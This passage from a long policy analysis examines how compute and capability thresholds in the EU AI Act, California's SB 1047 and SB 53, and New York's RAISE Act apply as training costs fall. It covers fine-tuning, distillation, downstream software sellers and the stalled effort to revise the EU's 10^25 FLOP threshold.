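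The rates in the middle row, about 1.3 times a year for hardware and 3 times a year for algorithms, come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)*. The hardware rate is fairly solid, and older estimates put it at 1.4. The algorithm rate is very uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion (2026)* collects several attempts to measure it. An analysis of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023 found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold improvement per year, usually quoted as "3 times a year". But the 95% interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or from about 6.4 times a year down to 1.8. For image recognition, the halving time is 9 months, with an interval from 4 to 25 months.

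A newer estimate in the same collection covers the cost of running open models that reach a set score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions. With the effect of cheaper hardware removed, better algorithms cut that cost by an estimated factor of 3.22 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75. This is only indirect evidence about training, because it measures the cost of running models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put scores from many tests on one scale. Their estimates of efficiency gains were higher than earlier ones, though broadly consistent with them.

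Small differences in the yearly rate become large as they compound. After six years, an ability that first cost $100 million would cost about $1.5 million at a rate of 1.54 times a year, but about $220 at 6.75. These data are not enough to tell whether a capability threshold would by then cover a few dozen well-funded companies or anyone with a few hundred dollars to spend.

The figures of a few hundred dollars are probably wrong, even if the rate is right for now. They depend on every improvement carrying over to very small runs, and they cover only the final training run. A developer must first pay for data collection, staff and failed attempts, and none of those costs falls by a factor of 3 each year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that large training runs are difficult to engineer, so having the compute doesn't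 guarantee a good model.

Epoch AI's data on real models give some support to the middle row. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations and scores 126 on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one number. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later in December 2024, scores 133 and used 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a sixth as many. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of slightly under 3 a year, before any allowance for the higher score.

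Other pairs do not fit a smooth trend. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, has about the same score as Grok 4, released less than seven months earlier. According to estimates, Kimi K2.5 used 5.8 × 10^24 operations and Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26, about 86 times as many. Algorithms did not improve that much in seven months, but the Grok figure is speculative, and companies differ in how much performance they get from their compute. By these estimates, a threshold of 10^26 would cover Grok 4 but not Kimi K2.5, as would the EU's threshold of 10^25.

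The same data allow a rough test of how fast a capability threshold would have come to cover more models. Suppose a legislature had set the threshold at the score of o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024. By the end of January 2026, at least five open-weight models from Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai had passed that score, the first of them within eight months of o1's release. Each was trained with an estimated 4 to 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below both compute thresholds. The error ranges on the scores overlap, so one or two of the five might score below o1.

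This is the mechanism the critics describe, and it is fast. But these four developers are not much like the small software companies the critics have in mind. In the first year or so, the developers newly covered by a capability threshold are serious AI laboratories that use relatively little compute, and a legislator concerned about dangerous abilities might well want to cover them. The harder cases come later, when the cost has fallen by another factor of a hundred.

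### Old abilities spread while leaders find new ones

Pilz and colleagues use a simple model to explain why cheaper training does not make all developers equal. A developer invests i dollars. Hardware determines the compute budget this money buys, b = f_h(i), and algorithms determine the performance that budget produces, p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i)). Both functions improve over time. This lowers the investment needed for a given performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and raises the performance that a given investment buys, which they call the performance effect.

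The access effect is familiar from older technology. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvements also produce the performance effect, which gets less attention. A company that spends a thousand times as much as another benefits from them too, so it stays ahead and usually finds new abilities first.

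At the rates in the middle row of the table, a dollar buys 3.9 times as much effective compute each year. A developer with $1 million can match the $100 million model after about three years and five months. By then, a leader still spending $100 million would have a hundred times as much effective compute as at the start. Leaders have tripled their spending every year, which multiplies that hundredfold increase by another forty. They may also keep their best algorithms to themselves.

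A fixed capability threshold stays the same while the most worrying models get further above it. Each year the law starts to cover developers who are repeating what others did years before. Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of the largest investors can address the most severe risks "at least for a time", which gives a legislature some reason to concentrate on those investors. But they also expect dangerous abilities to spread as costs fall, making accidents and misuse more likely. So their argument supports treating the largest investors differently, but it doesn't show that other developers need no rules.

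They make one exception for tasks where performance has a ceiling, since followers can catch up on those. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and further spending barely improves their accuracy. If some dangerous ability has a similar ceiling, the followers will eventually be as dangerous as the leaders in that respect.

### Open models and distillation

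A company that wants last year's abilities usually doesn't need to train a model, because it can download one. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. Epoch took the strongest open model on each day and counted back to the last date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. Requiring the open model to have a strictly higher score raises the four-month lag to six.

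These numbers probably make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. Closed laboratories also do not always release their best work. The gap is somewhat longer in cyber skills. The summary page *Epoch AI's Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months as of October 2026. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten.

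AISI treats this lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed systems can use it to fix weaknesses before anyone can download equally capable models without safeguards. According to Pilz and colleagues, the success of society's defences depends on this interval. It lasts months, while a small developer would have to wait years for training costs to fall.

So access to capable models spreads much faster than the ability to train them. Because good models are so easy to get, the number of developers over a capability threshold should grow more slowly than the table of costs suggests. But a law that addresses wide access only once training is cheap would come too late.

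Distillation falls between downloading a model and training one. A developer has a large model, the teacher, produce many answers, then trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate them. The student gains much of the teacher's ability in the tasks it practised, using a small fraction of the compute. If a law counts only the operations used to train the student, distillation keeps capable models under a compute threshold, though a capability threshold would still apply to them.

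The saving is partly due to not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Because the teacher has to be trained first, distillation can spread an ability but can't easily produce it for the first time. It also requires access to the teacher's answers, which a company can restrict. It is hard to tell how much of the short open-weight lag comes from distillation, because the data on training compute don't separate developers that found a better method from those that learned from a competitor's model. Some apparent algorithmic progress may be distillation.

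A model that is cheap to run can still exceed a compute threshold. According to Epoch AI, the price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. That is much faster than any estimate of algorithmic progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* attributes part of the difference to distillation and to overtraining, in which a developer trains a small model on far more data than would be economical if training were the only cost. Cutting the compute needed to run a model tenfold takes ten to a hundred times as much training compute, which is worthwhile when millions of people will use the model. A model that costs almost nothing to run inside an accounting program could therefore have taken more operations to train than an equally able model that costs more to run. Falling prices for AI services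 may thus mean that more models will cross a compute threshold, rather than fewer.

### A count of models is not a count of companies

The 33 models on the mid-2025 list came from 12 developers, and more than half came from three of them: OpenAI made eight, Google six and Anthropic five. If the ratio of models to developers stayed the same, the 235 models that Epoch AI projects above 10^26 by 2030 would come from about 85 developers. Keeping the ratio constant is a guess, since a less concentrated industry would have more developers with one or two models each. But even if a different company made every model in the aggressive scenario, there would be 528 companies worldwide.

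The totals are also cumulative, so they include models that their developers will have withdrawn by 2030. They don't show how many companies will be training a covered model at any one time. Epoch AI lists forecasting the number of developers as future work.

Covering 235 models may be a serious problem for a regulator with a small staff, but that number would still be very small compared with the number of companies that write software, most of which train no large model. The forecasts also don't measure how much use each model gets. One of the 235 might go unused, while another might answer requests from a hundred thousand programs.

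## When does a rule on models reach the software built on them?

Threshold laws mostly give duties to the company that trained a model, even if a hundred thousand programs use that model. The sellers of those programs come under such a law only if something they did with the model makes them responsible too. The table shows how these laws would apply to a seller in five cases, assuming another company trained the large model. It leaves out rules about particular uses of AI, which don't depend on any threshold.

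| The seller's product | EU AI Act | SB 1047 as passed (vetoed) | SB 53 and New York's amended law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calls a covered model over the internet | No model duties | None | None |
| Contains a model the seller fine-tuned | Model duties above a third of the original training compute | Full duties from 3 × 10^25 operations, if they cost over $10 million | Probably none, unless the seller's own training is on a frontier scale |
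| Wraps a covered model in tools and agents | Probably no model duties | None | None |
| Ships a small distilled model | Basic model duties if the small model is general-purpose | None, unless the small model is itself covered | None, unless the small model is itself covered |
| Has code that a covered model wrote, but no model | None | None | None |

### A program that calls a model

The accounting program with a button for reminder letters is the simplest case. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the company that first supplies the model to a business in the EU as the model's provider, so that company has the duties for models. The business that builds the model into a system may be the system's provider, and must then follow any rules the Act has for that kind of system. The guidelines are not binding, and the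 EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Law firms read the Act the same way. Freshfields finds no specific obligations for companies that only use somebody else's general-purpose model. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* adds that a company selling a system under its own brand remains only a system provider, even if it uses the model through an API (a connection that lets one program send requests to another) or fine-tunes it modestly.

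There is an exception for models whose developers have clearly excluded the EU from the places where they can be distributed or used. If a software company obtains such a model outside the EU, builds it into a product and sells the product in the EU anyway, the Commission regards the company as the model's provider. The company would then have the same duties as an AI laboratory, even if it had trained nothing itself. Firms can avoid this by reading the licence, but the exception would matter much more if the makers of popular models began to exclude the EU.

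The American laws are simpler here. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended, defines a frontier developer much as California's law does, with a few extra qualifiers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The accounting firm has neither trained a frontier model nor begun training one, so it isn't a frontier developer in either state. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that New York's heavier duties apply to large developers rather than to companies that deploy AI.

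### Fine-tuning and the one-third rule

A company that changes a model is harder to classify, because enough further training effectively produces a new model. The AI Act doesn't specify when that happens. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company becomes a provider only if its modification causes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". Their indicative test is whether the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

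For large models of the usual kind, the guidelines give the approximation C ≈ 6PD, where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens (the word fragments that language models read). By this formula, training an open model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The accounting firm would become a provider if its fine-tuning used a third of that, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning the model on 100 million tokens of old letters takes about 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, which is one fifty-thousandth of that threshold.

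P is the same in both calculations, so it cancels, and the rule depends only on the amount of training data. The firm would become a provider only if it trained the model on more than five trillion tokens, which is a third of what the original developer used and more text than any accounting firm has in its letters.

If a much larger company trains the model on another six trillion tokens, which takes 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, it becomes the provider of the modified model. It must document its changes, but not the original model, for regulators and for businesses that build on the modified model. It must also adopt a copyright policy for the new training data and publish a summary of that data. If it is based outside the EU, it needs a representative there.

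This company would have no systemic-risk duties. The guidelines also count the compute behind any existing weights that a developer starts from, but the original and the modification add up to 8.8 × 10^24, which is below the threshold of 10^25. With nine trillion tokens instead of six, the total would be just over 10^25, and the Act would presume the result to be a systemic-risk model.

If the original model is already a systemic-risk model, a company that exceeds the one-third threshold takes on all the duties for such models. It must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

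Modifiers often don't know how much compute the original took. If they can't estimate it either, the guidelines replace the unknown figure with the relevant threshold. The line is then a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, for systemic-risk models, and a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22, for other general-purpose models. (The Commission uses 10^23 as an indication that a model is general-purpose at all.)

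This makes the rule stricter for a company that lacks information. If a model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, a third of its actual compute is more than 3.3 × 10^24, and the same reasoning applies to the lower figure. In the example, the limit would fall from five trillion tokens to about 80 billion. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* cites an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^25 FLOP cost $7 million to $10 million. At that price, 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP would cost around $23,000 to $33,000. Many small software companies could spend that much, and the same money will buy more training as computing gets cheaper. The 3.3 × 10^22 figure supports the critics more than anything else in the European rules on modification.

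The rule that can make a firm a provider for modifying a model probably won't apply to many firms soon. Companies that keep their training compute secret often keep the weights to themselves too, so customers fine-tune the model through the supplier's API. The guidelines leave open whether the customer or the supplier is then the modifier, though control of the weights is an important factor. A small firm that did become a provider would have only the basic duties, and only for its own changes.

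The Commission thinks few modifications currently meet the one-third test, but that more may do so as companies use more compute to modify models. According to Pinsent Masons's article on the draft guidelines, the AI Office assumed no modification then in operation would bring systemic-risk duties. The one-third line has an advantage over most fixed thresholds because it rises with the size of the original model. The two fallback figures stay the same unless the Commission changes the thresholds behind them.

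### Copies combined with other software

SB 1047 had the wording closest to the critics' claim. As the California Legislature passed it, the bill defined a "covered model derivative" to include an unmodified copy of a covered model, some fine-tuned copies, copies modified in other ways, and any copy "combined with other software". Modifications included giving the model access to tools or data. An agent (a program in which a model acts by itself, such as by sending emails or running code) that contained a copy of a covered model would therefore have been a derivative, and so would an accounting program that ran on such a copy.

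SB 1047 gave the safety duties for derivatives to the developer of the covered model and gave none to the company that built the agent. The definitions alone could reasonably suggest that the bill covered a great deal of software, but a definition doesn't create a duty until another clause requires someone to do something. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* found obligations only for developers and for operators of large computing clusters, apart from a ban on retaliation against whistleblowers that also applied to developers' contractors.

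The original developer's safety protocol had to describe how it tested for the risks of later modifications. The developer also had to take reasonable care that derivatives of its model would not cause or materially enable a catastrophe, and it could not release the model if derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of one.

The bill limited this responsibility. The developer had to be able to shut down only the derivatives it controlled, not copies that others had downloaded. It also was not responsible for harm from a combination of software if the covered model had not materially contributed to that harm. Even so, a company that published its weights would have had to consider changes it could neither see nor prevent. If that had persuaded some companies to keep their weights private, software firms that relied on free models would have lost them, even though the bill did not regulate those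 firms.

A company that fine-tuned a covered model became a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. At Clark's price, that many operations would have cost $21 million to $30 million, so the compute threshold was at first harder to reach than the spending threshold. A company that stayed below either threshold had no duties for its version.

The definition of a fine-tuned derivative oddly covered copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under the literal wording, a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 was not a derivative unless the person who fine-tuned it also combined it with other software, as happens in nearly every product. The legislature probably meant to protect people who fine-tuned cheaply, but they had no duties anyway, so the wording affected only how far the original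 developer had to answer for their work.

The European test is less clear for tools and agents than for fine-tuning. Wrapping a model in software uses no training compute, so it can never exceed a third of the compute used to train the original. But the Commission's underlying standard is a significant change in what the model can do, and good tools can cause one. Because the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could argue that an unusually powerful agent amounts to a new model. Nothing in the guidelines suggests that it plans to, and they treat building a model into a system as an ordinary activity of downstream businesses.

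California's current law, SB 53, also places the duty on the model's developer. According to the California Assembly's committee analysis, the law excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A frontier developer may therefore have to consider what its model could do inside an agent that someone else builds, but the builder has no duty under the statute.

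### Small models taught by large ones

Suppose the accounting firm has the large model write letters, uses them to train a small model that runs on customers' computers, and then stops calling the large one. The firm has now trained its own model, so the one-third rule no longer helps it.

When a developer trains a model on the output of another model, called the teacher, the European Commission's guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher from the new model's total. If the training data isn't public, they include the compute the teacher used to generate it, even for answers the developer discarded. If a developer generates a hundred samples and keeps ten, the compute for all hundred counts.

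Suppose training the teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, writing the letters took 2 × 10^23, and training the student took 5 × 10^23. For the systemic-risk threshold, the firm adds the compute for the letters to the compute for training the student, and the total of 7 × 10^23 is far below 10^25. To decide whether the student is a general-purpose model, the firm counts only the 5 × 10^23 that directly adjusted the student's parameters, which is above the indicative figure of 10^23.

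At Clark's price, the student's training would cost $350,000 to $500,000, and a run of 10^23 FLOP only $70,000 to $100,000. So the lowest level of the EU's system can already reach ordinary software companies, but only if they train a model with broad abilities. In one example in the guidelines, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP isn't general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech. A student that writes only payment reminders shouldn't count as general-purpose either. If it kept most of the teacher's range of abilities, the firm would have the basic duties on documentation, copyright and training data.

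Harned noted in 2024 that a company might get around the 10^25 threshold by keeping a large teacher model out of the European market and selling only its student. He doubted this would work, because the Act also allows regulators to judge a model by its capabilities. The later guidelines make it easier to keep the student under the threshold, because they don't count the compute used to train the teacher. But they may still block this plan, because they treat a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product it sells. A teacher that exists only to produce a commercial student might fit that description.

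New York's legislature tried to cover distilled models directly. As introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one produced from such a model by "knowledge distillation". The distilled model had to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the original, so a small model for writing reminder letters would probably not have counted. The clause also covered only one generation of distillation, because the original model itself had to meet the compute and cost tests.

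The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, covered a distilled model only if the compute used to distill it cost more than $5 million. Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) called this a trap for start-ups. In the law firm's example, a company with $30 million in capital that had spent $5 million on distillation would have had to write and maintain safety protocols.

The example leaves out the bill's spending test. In the New York State Senate's June text, those duties applied only to a "large developer", which must have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. The start-up would have spent about a twentieth of that. The clause mattered mainly to companies that met the spending test, because it stopped them avoiding the safety duties by releasing a distilled version of a large model.

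Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments removed the distillation clause and the $100 million cost test, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). They also replaced the spending test for large developers with California's revenue test. When the law takes effect in January 2027, a distilled model will count only if it meets the compute threshold itself.

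### Code with no model inside

A programmer might check and then sell an accounting program that a covered model wrote in full. The program calculates taxes by fixed rules and contains no model. If AI comes to write most code, this group could become the largest of the five.

None of these laws imposes a duty on someone for selling an ordinary program that a model wrote. SB 1047 defined derivatives as copies of a covered model, and a program isn't a copy of the model that wrote it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define developers by the models they train. Under the EU's Act, a program that only follows rules set by its human author is not normally an AI system, and having a model write the code for those rules doesn't obviously change that.

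In the EU, a company that trains its own coding model may owe duties as the model's provider even if it never sells the model. The Commission may consider the model to be on the market if the company uses it for work essential to its products. The company would still owe no duties for the code the model writes.

### How the effects reach other companies

A law that does not apply to a software company can still change what the company's supplier demands of it. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) lists terms that a model provider might put in a licence to manage the uncertainty over modified models. They include a right to audit the customer, limits on fine-tuning, and a duty to supply documents. A customer might also have to pay for updated disclosures, or compensate the provider for a fine that the customer's breach caused.

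Terms like these can apply to customers of any size, since no threshold exempts them. But suppliers want to sell, which limits how demanding the terms are. A supplier has little reason to audit an accounting firm that only calls its model, but much more reason to audit a firm that retrains the weights. Providers of free models have less room to impose such terms, because they lose the Act's exemption for open-source models if they restrict use too heavily. They may still add proportionate restrictions for safety.

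SB 1047 would have voided the most worrying kind of contract, one that shifted a developer's liability under the bill to customers in exchange for access to its products. New York's March 2025 text had almost the same clause, but the June version dropped it and preserved a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a harm. Neither clause would have stopped a supplier from raising its prices or forbidding certain uses.

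Some rules on model providers are meant to help downstream companies. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must tell businesses that build on their models what the models are for, how to integrate them, their technical specifications and what kind of data went into training. An accounting firm that builds on a model doesn't have to produce this information, though it may have to read it. Providers of open-source models below the systemic-risk class may be exempt, so a firm that builds on one of those models might get less information.

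Incident reporting requirements could give model developers a reason to watch their customers more closely, since developers can't report what they don't know. New York's governor addressed part of this problem in a memo when she signed the RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces the memo, which lets a developer describe the limits of its knowledge when it reports on a model that an unaffiliated company has modified. This makes it easier for a developer to report honestly without inspecting every product built on its model.

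Customer checks are another way a rule on models could indirectly reach software companies. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer using enough compute to train a covered model. They would also have had to record the customer's business purpose and means of payment, assess whether it intended to train such a model, keep records for seven years and be able to shut down its computing resources. The smallest cluster in the definition had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, so it would have needed almost twelve days at full speed to complete 10^26 operations. A firm renting a few chips to fine-tune a model would have used far less compute than that. A company using that much to run a popular product might have faced the same checks, even if it had never trained a model.

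### Rules about uses are a different matter

Some AI laws apply to a product because of what it does, regardless of how much compute was used to train the model. The EU's rules for high-risk systems cover certain uses in areas such as employment, including ranking job applicants. Colorado's SB 205, which Inside Global Tech contrasts with SB 1047, addresses algorithmic discrimination against consumers.

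Rules about uses apply separately from a compute threshold, though critics sometimes count them as part of its reach. If the legislature raised its threshold to 10^30 operations, every model on the market would be exempt from the threshold law, but the company selling the recruitment program would have the same duties as before. Rules about uses could eventually extend AI law to most software. That would be a reason to argue about those rules, since a higher compute threshold would not narrow them.

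### What companies actually do with models

The third premise in the critics' argument, that duties pass from models to the products that use them, is false as a general description of these laws. A seller acquires a model provider's duties when it acts much like a model developer, by training its own model or changing an existing one on a very large scale. The exception is a seller that acquires these duties by selling in the EU a model whose maker has excluded the EU. The premise is more accurate about indirect effects, because a supplier can pass on costs and conditions to any customer.

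It is harder to establish how often companies cross the threshold. A Commission spokesperson says in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* that many European businesses don't develop their own general-purpose models. The Commission also says in its FAQ that it expects "the vast majority of developers" to be able to build on existing models without excessive burden.

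These statements come from a regulator that wanted to reassure businesses, and they don't distinguish between companies that train a model, fine-tune one or only call one. The cost figures still make the reassurance believable. In the worked example, a company needed trillions of tokens to pass the true one-third line, which would take $1.5 million to $2.1 million of compute at Clark's price. Most firms that fine-tune a model want it to learn their own documents or style, which takes a tiny fraction of that.

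The fourth premise, that most software will come to use covered models, is plausible but unproven. Surveys of how many businesses use AI can't settle it, because a business can use AI without selling software that does. For example, a law firm's staff may use a chatbot though the firm sells no software, and a software company may use AI to write a program that has no model in it. Testing the premise would require knowing what share of programs on sale call or contain a covered model.

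The share of software that relies on a regulated model also depends on the threshold. The EU's basic rules start at around 10^23 FLOP, which is typically what it takes to train a model with about a billion parameters, so they already cover the model behind nearly any program that writes text with a commercial language model. Far fewer programs need a model above 10^26 FLOP, since a much smaller one can do tasks such as writing a polite reminder letter. As running costs fall, software companies may add larger models to ordinary programs, or they may find that small ones are good enough.

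## How far do the laws in force reach, and can they be updated?

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both put developers into two tiers, with light duties in the lower and heavy duties in the upper. A developer enters the upper tier by using more training compute in Europe, and by earning more revenue in California. Neither lower tier has a minimum company size, so as computing gets cheaper, smaller developers will enter those tiers first.

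| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Who can change the threshold | Coverage if nobody acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | About 10^23 FLOP (an indicator) | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | The Commission, through new guidelines | Grows, including among small companies |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | 10^25 FLOP (a presumption) | The same, plus testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | The Commission, through a delegated act | Grows, unless many providers win exemptions |
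| SB 53, all frontier developers | More than 10^26 operations | Short transparency report, incident reports | The California legislature | Grows, slowly reaching smaller companies |
| SB 53, large frontier developers | The same, plus revenue above $500 million | The same, plus a safety framework and risk assessments | The California legislature | Grows only among high-revenue companies |
| New York's amended RAISE Act | As in California, with both tiers | Similar to California's | The New York legislature | As in California |
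| Illinois SB 315 | California's definition of a frontier model | Transparency, safety frameworks, incident reports | The Illinois legislature | As in California for the compute test |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | California's definition of a frontier model | None until Congress passes it | Congress | None until Congress passes it |
| US executive order of June 2, 2026 | A classified test of cyber capabilities | None; early government access is voluntary | Federal agencies, with the final decision left to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Grows if the pass mark stays the same |

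### Europe's lower threshold

The lower European threshold covers far more models than the better-known 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* defines a general-purpose model as one that took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language. Its provider has the basic duties on documentation, copyright and training data. The 10^23 figure comes from the Commission's guidelines, not the Act, so the Commission can change it by revising the guidelines.

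At Jack Clark's price, a 10^23 FLOP training run costs $70,000 to $100,000. Hardware improvements of 1.3 times a year would alone cut that to between $15,000 and $21,000 in six years. Tens of thousands of companies could afford this, but most would have no reason to do it, since they can download a much better model for free. A company of any size that did train and sell its own general language model would have the basic duties.

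This tier will also grow on August 2, 2027. According to a European Commission FAQ, the Act will apply from that date to general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, so their providers will be covered even if they train nothing new.

### The presumption at 10^25

The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the Act's text as of July 27, 2026, still has the original 10^25 FLOP presumption for systemic-risk models. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade press article, cites an estimate by Austria's regulator that Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Anyone can download that model, so models above the threshold are already in wide circulation.

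The presumption is a poor match for the definition behind it, because Article 3(64) compares a model with the most advanced ones. The presumption covers the original GPT-4, which is above the threshold, but not DeepSeek-V3, which is below it despite scoring higher on Epoch AI's index. By late 2026, neither model was close to the frontier.

The Act has two ways to correct such errors. First, the Commission can designate a model that is below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models in the class, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. According to the Commission's FAQ, a model's autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive. A small model can therefore end up with the heavy duties, which could not happen under a pure compute threshold.

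The other correction lets a provider contest its model's classification. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. With that notification, under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider may argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the class.

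How far this narrows the law depends on which arguments the Commission accepts. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, describes Article 52 as a chance for providers to show that a model is less capable than the most advanced ones. This reading fits Article 3(64) and would tie the European threshold to the frontier for any provider that made that argument. But Article 52 is worded in terms of systemic risk, so a provider might show that its model trails the leaders and still fail to show that it poses no such risk.

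The word "exceptionally" is also a problem for Maldonado's reading. If fifty new models a year passed 10^25 while trailing the frontier, their providers could hardly all be exceptions, and the Commission would have to judge fifty sets of arguments. A rebuttal procedure works well for a few odd cases, such as a model that used a huge amount of compute on a narrow range of data, but it is a poor substitute for changing the threshold.

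The provider may present its arguments when it notifies the Commission, but Article 52 doesn't expressly give it a right to later reassessment if its model was at the frontier when it crossed 10^25 and has since fallen far behind. The reassessment it does provide for applies to models that the Commission has designated itself, at the earliest six months after a decision and only for new reasons.

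The European Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. Its July 2026 press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, named no such models, and no public list seems to have appeared by late November. The class may still contain models, because the Act's duties apply to any model above 10^25 FLOP even if the Commission hasn't designated it, but outsiders can't count them without a list.

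### The dispute over raising the European threshold

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, which amends a detail of a law without reopening the whole law. The European Parliament and the member governments may object, but they don't have to negotiate a new text. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, taking account of developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. But the article sets no deadline, and the Commission decides when a change is necessary.

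Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that by July 2025, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent researchers to warn about the dangers of advanced AI, also supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. Article 52 already contains such a mechanism, so they presumably wanted one that was broader or easier to use. They may not have wanted the higher threshold that France and Germany sought.

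The Commission said it would brief the member states on its plans that September. It preferred to keep the threshold out of its wider effort to simplify EU digital law. In December its research arm, the Joint Research Centre, published six reports relevant to how the Act regulates general-purpose models, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*. An internal note from February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

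A review doesn't have to lead to a new threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't promised an update, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. In July the EU amended the Act through a package known as the Omnibus. The package postponed the rules for high-risk uses, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that it did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models.

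On November 16, the AI Office, which enforces these duties within the Commission, presented the Act's advisory forum with a review of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). There was still no public sign of a delegated act on the threshold by then.

This is the best evidence so far for the critics' fifth premise, that nobody will update the law in time. The Commission had the legal power to change the threshold, two large member states wanted it to, and respected experts agreed that the number was out of date. Yet sixteen months after the reports of July 2025, the threshold was still 10^25. If a regulator can't agree on a new number while the threshold covers a few dozen well-known models, it might find agreement no easier later.

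There are also decent reasons to hesitate before raising the threshold. A tenfold increase would have removed all but two of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list from the presumption, possibly including some that a safety regulator wanted to watch. The Commission could designate the dangerous ones individually, but the same February note listed the criteria for systemic risk among its lower priorities. If the Commission raised the threshold without working on the criteria, it would depend on a procedure it had not finished preparing.

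Bertuzzi also points to a tension between adapting the rules and keeping them predictable. A company planning a long training run wants to know which duties will apply when the run ends. Predictability is a stronger argument against lowering the threshold than against raising it, since few companies would object to losing a duty they had prepared for.

### The first information requests

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. A law firm's article on Mondaq gives August 29, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on August 26. The requests are a rare indication of how many companies the Act reaches in practice.

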